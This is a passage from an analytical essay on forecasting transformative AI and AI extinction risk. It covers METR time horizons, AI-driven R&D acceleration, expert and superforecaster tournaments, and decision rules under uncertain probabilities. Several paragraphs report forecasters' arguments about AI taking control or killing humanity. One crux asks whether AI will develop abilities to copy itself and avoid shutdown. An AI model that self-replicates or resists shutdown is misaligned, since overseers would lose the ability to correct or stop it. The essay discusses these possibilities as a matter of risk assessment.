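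The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, avoids some of this trouble because METR has plenty of tasks near that length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied both figures from METR's data file in October.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
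| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

Between the last two models, the 50% horizon (middle column) doubled, but the 80% horizon (right-hand column) rose by only 6%. Whether the improvement looks large or negligible therefore depends on the measure, and the intervals around all these numbers are too wide for either measure to provide much evidence.

METR has since expanded its set of tasks. It published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the second half of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when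 METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The 16-hour ceiling reflected the old set of tasks rather than a limit on AI. The newer results matter more for dates because they suggest that progress depends on whether a computer can check the answer. Developers train models by rewarding correct solutions, which works well for code and mathematics. This is much harder for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

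### From a longer task to a different society

Forecasting transformative AI also requires estimating how the length of tasks AI can complete translates into effects on society, and no trend line covers that step. METR gives three reasons why even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. The people it timed were new to each task, so an employee who knows the project would do far more in eight hours. The tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and AI does worse when tasks are messy.

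Reliability is another problem. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a model that fails half the time isn't doing the job, and that software engineers often oversee projects lasting months or years. He is right that a 50% horizon shows little about dependable work. However, METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the projected date by a roughly fixed amount. METR has not measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

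OpenAI and Google have published figures for their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses them to estimate that 80% time horizons on real internal tasks are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure allows for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's chart and an index of benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as high.

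Part of this gap comes from whose working speed is used to measure the length of a task. Naam acknowledges that an expert may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed. If the whole factor of ten applied at OpenAI, only a factor of about three would be left to explain. He also grants that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. But he argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the delay has no fixed length.

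The table below shows how much these choices matter. Its figures are calculated from May 2026, using the 4-hour 80% horizon that Naam reads from METR's chart for Mythos, on the assumption that the trend continues and the gap with real work stays at a factor of 33.

| Milestone | Doublings needed | If each takes 89 days | If each takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's task on METR's chart, at 50% | 3.4 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
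| The same at 80% | 5.4 | August 2027 | March 2029 |
| A month's real work inside an AI company, at 80% | 10.4 | November 2028 | December 2031 |
| A year's real work, at 80% | 14.0 | October 2029 | November 2033 |

The dates run from 2027 to 2033, even though every row relies on the same chart and assumes the trend continues at the same rate. Even the last row describes only software work at a technology company. An AI that could do this work would not yet have changed how hospitals, farms or courts operate, and the people who run them may not want to change quickly.

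Davidson's definition of AGI also excludes an AI that costs more than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July cost comparison based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent working time worth roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt and estimated the budget above which a human would be better value. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the two best models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. AI was sometimes cheaper for small improvements, but people were better value at larger budgets. This was one contest, with very uncertain estimates of human costs, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of research.

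### Whether progress is speeding up

All the dates in the table would change if AI began to speed up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in charge and mainly used the models as assistants.

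METR's overall judgement was more cautious than the interval suggests. It put the true acceleration on well-defined tasks between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A hypothetical milestone ten years away at the old pace would be 7.7 years away at 1.3 times that pace and 3.3 years away at 3 times. If the acceleration continued to grow, the milestone would be closer still.

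Caution is also warranted because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index again favours tasks that are easy to check. Infobae notes METR's concern that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Naam adds that some of the company's gains came from catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that finding.

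Evidence from the wider industry is mixed. The research organisation Epoch AI found that on three measures of ability, models trained to reason step by step were improving two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, and Epoch could not settle on a growth rate because several curves fitted the data well. There is good evidence that progress has sped up, but a forecaster who wants a date also has to know whether the faster pace will last, and a year of data from one company can't establish that.

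### What each forecast is about

Forecasts that seem to disagree often describe different events. Here are some from the past dozen years, with what each was meant to predict.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey (2014) | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 50% by 2040 |
| Davidson (2021) | Programs can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, as cheaply | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
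| Cotra (2022) | Transformative AI | 50% by 2040 |
| Metaculus (August 2022) | AGI | 50% by 2041 |
| AI Futures Project (April 2025) | AI passes human level, then reaches superintelligence | Mid-2027, then early 2028 |
| AI Futures Project (January 2026) | AI writes software autonomously, then superintelligence | Early 2030s, then 2034 |

Matching a typical worker in most professions is much easier than matching the best human at everything, so a consistent forecaster should give an earlier date for the first row than for the second. Writing software autonomously is easier still. Davidson's row is a starting estimate that leaves out the evidence about progress included in the other rows.

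People also drop conditions when they copy forecasts. The experts surveyed in 2014 gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years after the machine in the first row, and a 75% chance within thirty years. McAleese's summary gives these figures as 10% by 2042 and 75% by 2070. Those dates would follow only if that machine arrived in exactly 2040, but the experts gave it just a 50% chance of arriving by then.

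Wording alone can have a larger effect than any of this. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues, working with the research group AI Impacts, asked some machine learning researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The first group gave a 50% chance of this happening within about half a century, and the second within about 120 years. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. A gap of some seventy years can't reflect knowledge about AI. It suggests that many of these experts had no settled date in mind and came up with one when asked.

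This is a serious problem for any survey median. The answers still have some value, since the experts in both groups thought machines would probably take over human work eventually and could do so within a lifetime. But their medians can't support an argument that depends on the date being 2040 rather than 2060.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) concludes that most earlier attempts to forecast AI had not been very effective. Its main exception is chess. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

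The chess forecast worked because chess ratings measure what the forecasters wanted to predict, and Kasparov's rating was the level a computer had to reach. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that no such measure existed for general machine intelligence. METR's time horizon has since provided a trend to extrapolate, at least for software, but nobody knows what length of task an AI would have to complete to count as transformative. Someone who picks a week will forecast a much earlier date than someone who picks a decade, and past data can't show which is right.

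Recent forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor praised Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about technology but faulted those about society. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), which announced the project's first forecast, Scott Alexander listed three of Kokotajlo's earlier errors. American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that beat humans at the board game Diplomacy both came more than a year sooner than Kokotajlo had predicted, while the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive.

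HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, citing an article in *The Guardian*, reports that by January 2026 the project had pushed back its new forecast, moving autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

Ten months later, METR's findings at Anthropic surprised people in the opposite direction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that the acceleration is several months ahead of the original scenario. He notes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would be a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times, still well above Greenblatt's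 prediction.

These forecasters follow AI more closely than almost anyone, yet their central dates moved by several years within a single year, which shows that their estimates have low resilience. They had new evidence each time, so the changes don't show that they were unreasonable. But the dates are likely to move again, and quoting only the January delay to support scepticism is as selective as quoting only the November speed-up to support enthusiasm.

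### Decades or a date

Bayes's theorem can combine the evidence about progress with Davidson's starting points. In the three years since GPT-4, horizons on software tasks have grown from minutes to most of a working day or more. If half of the worlds in which AGI arrives by 2050 would look like this in 2026, and one in six of the other worlds would too, the likelihood ratio is 3. If only one in thirty of the other worlds would, the ratio is 15. Both ratios are illustrative.

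| Probability by 2050 without evidence of progress | With a likelihood ratio of 3 | With a likelihood ratio of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 84% |
| 12% | 30% | 68% |
| 6% | 16% | 49% |
| 2% | 6% | 25% |

Marcus might defend a ratio near 3 or below, because he thinks recent gains depend heavily on tools that suit programming and won't carry over to general intelligence. The November failures on open-ended tasks fit his view. Someone impressed by the acceleration at Anthropic would choose a higher ratio. But only one entry in the table is below 10%, and it requires both the most sceptical starting point and the weaker reading of the evidence. Anyone who thinks AGI before 2050 is too unlikely to consider would need a further argument.

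A substantial probability within a few decades is therefore reasonable, although "substantial" covers anything from about one in ten to four in five. The same evidence doesn't support a narrow range of dates. To defend 2028, or to exclude everything before 2040, a forecaster has to choose a doubling time, a standard of reliability, a discount for the difference between test tasks and real work, and a threshold for what counts as transforming society. Nobody has good evidence for the threshold, and varying the other three alone moved the estimated date for AI completing a month-long task from March 2027 to December 2031.

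Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive weakens estimates of existential risk less than one might expect. With the same starting points and ratios, the probability of AGI by 2100 ranges from 17% to 94%, a factor of between five and six. The estimates of AI risk that Aird collected differed by a factor of a thousand. Most of that disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on when AGI will arrive, because it concerns what happens afterwards.

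## Whether skill at forecasting extinction can be shown

A government that has no theory or past cases to rely on could still ask people who have forecast other things well. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Philip Tetlock works, did this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and other dangers.

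*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first answered alone, then discussed the questions online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and then argued in mixed groups, submitting new forecasts as they went. The researcher Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians.

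| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

"Extinction" included any fall in the human population below 5,000. The definition excluded futures in which AI takes control but keeps people alive, which Ord includes in his 1 in 10 estimate. The AI experts' medians come from only about 30 people.

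The medians also leave out most of the disagreement. For extinction by 2100, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and another quarter gave answers too low for Narayanan and Kapoor to distinguish from zero on FRI's graph. Near-term estimates varied even more. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

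### Why the answers span orders of magnitude

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who is sceptical of these estimates, starts from the fact that probabilities have no natural lower limit. Someone who has to guess the population of Tanzania knows that it is less than a billion and more than ten thousand, so the guess can be wrong by only so much. Nothing similar stops a guess about extinction from being a million times too high or too low.

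Data often help less than one would expect. Researchers have recorded the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, and these show a clear pattern in which larger attacks are rarer. When titotal extended the pattern to the death of all humanity, the result was a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next fifty years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower. For AI, there are too few deaths to fit a trend line at all, and the data would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

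How a question is asked can affect the answer as much as what the respondent knows. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%.

When FRI asked the same people to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead, after showing them examples of unlikely events such as being killed by lightning, their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than when they answered in percentages. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. Percentages bring to mind numbers between 1 and 100, and the odds of being killed by lightning bring to mind numbers in the millions. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. But at least one of the medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

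Modesty can also produce large errors. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and says there is a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. Scientists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower.

Estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several steps vary even more, as Carlsmith's did when he tried low and high values for all his premises. titotal also cites groupthink, since people may copy a figure from a well-known thinker. Copying would make estimates cluster, so it can't explain why they vary so much.

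### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither superforecasters nor experts changed the other's views much, even after months of comparing their reasons. Anchoring and modesty should matter less after that much discussion.

Sceptics among the forecasters said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others answered that an AI could use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once. Narayanan and Kapoor read these arguments and concluded that the forecasters were speculating much as anyone else would.

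Disagreement about dates doesn't explain the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that someone builds AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, up from the 0.225% the same people had given for extinction by AI. The AI experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates. But the later question wasn't limited to extinction by AI, and in the tournament superforecasters had given 1% to extinction from all causes, and experts in all fields 6%. The increase may therefore come from the wording. Even so, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters' when both assumed the same date.

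Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first observation is weak evidence, because anyone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give high estimates for 2100 and ordinary ones for next year. A simpler possible explanation is that both sides already knew the main arguments, so hearing them again gave nobody a reason to update.

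### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics of AI risk and eleven people concerned about it, chosen because they disagreed strongly. Lohn applied his triplets to these two groups. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in effective altruism. The groups' medians therefore don't represent superforecasters or experts in general, but the project was a good test of whether argument can resolve such a disagreement.

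Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their minds.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the people least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. But this may be because people who fear AI have more reason to study its safety, and the sceptical group studied the subject for weeks without becoming much more worried.

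Although their medians differed, the groups also made similar forecasts of AI's abilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

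The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The estimates are close, but Rosenberg and colleagues had extended the period and broadened the list of outcomes at the same time, so the sceptics could still think extinction very unlikely, even over a thousand years.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions due to be answered by 2030 that would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

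An invented example shows why the answer to one question settles so little. A concerned forecaster at 20% would move to 24% if METR found these abilities and to 14% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.12% would move to 0.4% or 0.05%. If METR finds the abilities, the gap between the two estimates grows from 19.9 to 23.6 percentage points, but their ratio falls from 167 to 60. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 14 points, but the ratio rises to 280. Both forecasters have responded sensibly to the same evidence, and whether it brings them closer together depends on whether one measures the difference between their estimates or the ratio.

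### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Neither project could score forecasts for 2100 against actual outcomes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those whose predictions were closest scored best.

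Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no better way to predict other people's answers than to work out the truth themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it did as well as ordinary scoring in tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, but they doubt that it works for AI, where more effort may not uncover useful evidence. Now that FRI has published the medians, participants in a future tournament could also simply start from those.

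Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 5% but every forecaster says 0.5%. Anyone who predicts that the others will say 0.5% gets a perfect score.

In the tournament, the people who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. But these groups contained only sixteen and five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' forecasts but not experts' forecasts, and that superforecasters form a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another.

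### How the near-term questions turned out

By mid-2025, FRI could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting each date separately). Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
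|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, could explain all four, in which case the evidence would be closer to 3 to 1.

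The experts were also too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts who expected rapid change in their own field were therefore more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

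Both did much better than members of the public. However, the typical participant didn't beat a simple forecast that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the forecast that trends would continue.

Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term extinction risk. This record therefore gives little reason to choose between the high and low estimates, though it doesn't show that they are equally good.

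More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has said so, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1, if he hasn't.

People still use the old estimates of extinction. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2026, Lohn still relied on the superforecasters' 0.38% and on the 2023 figures for the sceptical and concerned groups. Those forecasters had not yet seen most of the progress that later surprised them, and they might answer differently today.

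### Forecasts made decades ahead

Older forecasts might show whether anyone can predict events decades ahead, but many are too vague to score. As Open Philanthropy points out, even a clear forecast can become impossible to check if governments stop collecting the data. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that were still checkable in 2022. Participants had estimated which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

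Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on borders than on nuclear weapons. So knowledge can sometimes help people forecast 25 years ahead, contrary to the strongest scepticism about long-range forecasting.

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They required between 5% and 25% of cases to change over 25 years, so that forecasters had something to predict and past experience to learn from, neither of which extinction offers. They also list serious weaknesses in their study, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for participants to think.

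The researchers then scored the forecasts again as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Their good record therefore depends partly on the absence of a nuclear war, and nobody knows how likely one was. The problem is worse for extinction, because anyone alive to check the forecasts will find that the people who gave low estimates scored better.

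### How many questions would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to support their claim that no realistic track record would expose a forecaster who overestimates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case she says 1%, even if the true probability is one in a million.

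Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, saying 1% instead of *p* adds an average of (0.01 − *p*)² to the penalty. This averages about 0.000033 over the questions where *p* is below 1%. Only one question in a hundred is in that range, so the average over all questions is 0.00000033. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, the average over all questions is 0.000025.

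Luck easily hides differences this small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the variance of an average over *N* questions is 0.1/*N*. For the typical effect of luck to be as small as the difference between the forecasters, *N* must be about

- 0.1/0.000025², or 160 million, with the logarithmic score;
- 0.1/0.00000033², or about 900 billion, with the Brier score.

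They round these to a hundred million and a trillion, and conclude that such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on giving the two forecasters different questions. Most of the luck then comes from questions on which both would have given the same answer. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out, and around 100,000 questions are enough with either score. About 1,000 of these would have a true probability below 1%. The second forecaster would expect ten of those events to happen, and on average only five would.

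The mix of questions matters even more. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 independent questions about rare events, each with a true chance of 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who says 1% every time expects ten events. If she were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, but at the true rate it is 90%. The test would almost certainly show that her forecasts are too high. For a forecaster who never goes below 0.1%, the test would need about 3,000 questions before the chance of seeing no events, if her forecasts were right, fell to 5%.

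Independent questions are hard to find. A thousand questions about unlikely AI accidents over the next five years might all depend on a few developments, such as how quickly companies give AI systems more control. They could then provide little more evidence than a handful of independent questions, just as the four AI tests in the tournament might amount to a single surprise.

Even a forecaster who passed a test with independent questions would have shown skill only on the kinds of events the test covered, and nobody has shown that such skill carries over to extinction. Someone with an excellent record on a thousand rare events could still have no better grounds than anyone else for choosing between extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

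## Whether the right action depends on the exact figure

A government doesn't need to choose between 0.38% and 3%, the tournament medians for extinction by AI, if it would do the same thing in either case. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of a risk whose loss would be 1,000 units (all the figures for this measure are invented). If the probability of the loss is *p*, buying the measure gains

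0.1 × *p* × 1,000 − 1 = 100*p* − 1

units on average, so it pays for itself when the probability is above 1%. An official whose range runs from 2% to 20% should buy it, because she expects to gain between 1 and 19 units whichever probability in the range she uses. Research to narrow the range would be a waste of money for this decision.

With a range of 0.38% to 3%, her expected outcome could be anything from a loss of 0.62 units to a gain of 2. This range is narrower than the other in relative terms, since its top is about eight times its bottom instead of ten. The right action depends on the exact figure only because the break-even point of 1% lies inside the range.

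### Three rules for the same range

The official could choose a single probability from the range and maximise expected value. The midpoint between 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%, and at that probability the measure is worth buying. On a logarithmic scale the midpoint is 1.07%, and she gains almost nothing by buying it. She could also weight the two medians by how much she trusts each group, and should then buy if the AI experts get more than about 24% of the weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. If she took that advice literally, she would use 0.38% and would not buy the measure.

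In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the worst-case rule that avoids Elga's objection to ranges. The official finds each option's lowest expected value across her range, then chooses the option for which that value is highest.

| | Expected outcome at 0.38% | Expected outcome at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Don't buy | −3.8 | −30 |
| Buy | −4.4 | −28 |

Both options do worst at 3%, where buying gives −28 and not buying gives −30, so she buys. The rule compares total outcomes, and the worst total comes from a large risk. Someone who looks only at what the purchase gains or loses will mistakenly refuse, because they will think the worst case is wasting 0.62 units on a small risk.

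For this measure, the rule amounts to using the top of the range. If an expert persuaded her to raise the top from 3% to 30%, the most she would pay for it would rise from 3 units to 30, but lowering the bottom to zero would not change that amount. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

Mogensen discusses a more permissive rule, unanimity, which philosophers call maximality. Under this rule, she should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in her range. With a range of 0.38% to 3%, she prefers neither option and may choose either. Mogensen thinks unanimity is attractive mainly because it requires no preference where the evidence supports none. But it also lets people refuse both of Elga's bets and so turn down a guaranteed $5.

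Having no preference is different from thinking the options are equally good. If the official thought they were exactly equal, any discount would persuade her to buy. But if the price falls from 1 unit to 0.9, the break-even probability falls to 0.9%, which is still inside her range, so she still has no preference. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. Buying would be better at every probability in her range only if the price fell below 0.38.

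Unanimity can also permit an option that isn't the best under any probability. Suppose a half measure costs 0.6 units and removes a twentieth of the risk. It is worse than doing nothing when the probability is below 1.2%, and worse than the full measure when it is above 0.8%, so at least one alternative is better at every probability. But neither is better across the whole range, so unanimity permits the half measure. A stricter rule, which permits only options that are best under some probability in the range, would exclude it. Unanimity would also exclude it if she could toss a coin between the full measure and nothing, because the toss would remove the same share of the risk for only 0.5 units, on average, and so be better at every probability.

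With the range of 2% to 20%, all three rules lead her to buy the full measure. She most needs a rule when the break-even point falls inside the range, and that is the only case in which the three disagree.

### When the size of the loss is uncertain

People who say that uncertainty makes a risk worse may mean that it raises the probability or that it raises the expected loss. The expected loss can rise even if the probability does not. Suppose the official settles on 0.38% but now thinks the loss, which she had put at 1,000 units, is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000. The average loss is then 5,050 units, so the break-even probability falls to about 0.2% and she should buy. The average rises because her original figure is 9,000 units too low if the loss is 10,000, but only 900 too high if the loss is 100. If she had instead thought the loss equally likely to be 0 or 2,000, the average would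 still be 1,000 and her decision would not change.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman presented an extreme version of this idea, which he called the dismal theorem. Climate scientists have too little data to say how unlikely extreme warming is, and he argued that this leaves a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. The invented figures below compare a thin tail with a fat one.

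| Loss | Thin tail: probability | Added to expected loss | Fat tail: probability | Added to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 0.25% | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | 0.01 | 0.125% | 1,250 |

If both patterns continue forever, the probability of some loss is about 1% with the thin tail and 2% with the fat one. But the expected loss is 11 units with the thin tail and is infinite with the fat one.

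Weitzman combined a fat tail with a common assumption in economics, that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. Together these imply that guaranteeing one more unit to people in the future has infinite expected value, and that people today should therefore give up almost everything they have to provide it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis then gives no sensible answer.

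William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in 2011 that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Many tails are not fat enough, and the value of consumption may not grow without limit. If it did, Nordhaus pointed out, a society should pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of total ruin from any cause, which no society does.

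Weitzman accepted that the losses need some upper limit, but the answer can depend heavily on that limit. If no loss in the table can exceed a million units, the expected loss with the fat tail is 1,560, and the official should pay up to 156 units to remove a tenth of that loss. If the limit is a billion, she should pay up to about 19,500. With the thin tail, she should pay up to 1.1 units under either limit. For extinction, the limit depends mostly on how many future lives people count. Someone who counts only people alive today has a limit of about eight billion deaths, while a longtermist may have no obvious limit.

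### A low bar for large harms

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) reaches a more moderate conclusion without relying on infinite losses. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. For example, if the loss in the official's case were a million units instead of 1,000, the break-even probability for the measure would fall from 1% to 0.001%.

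Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times that limit. Both groups in the tournament gave estimates far above it, so their disagreement doesn't affect whether the risk should be taken seriously.

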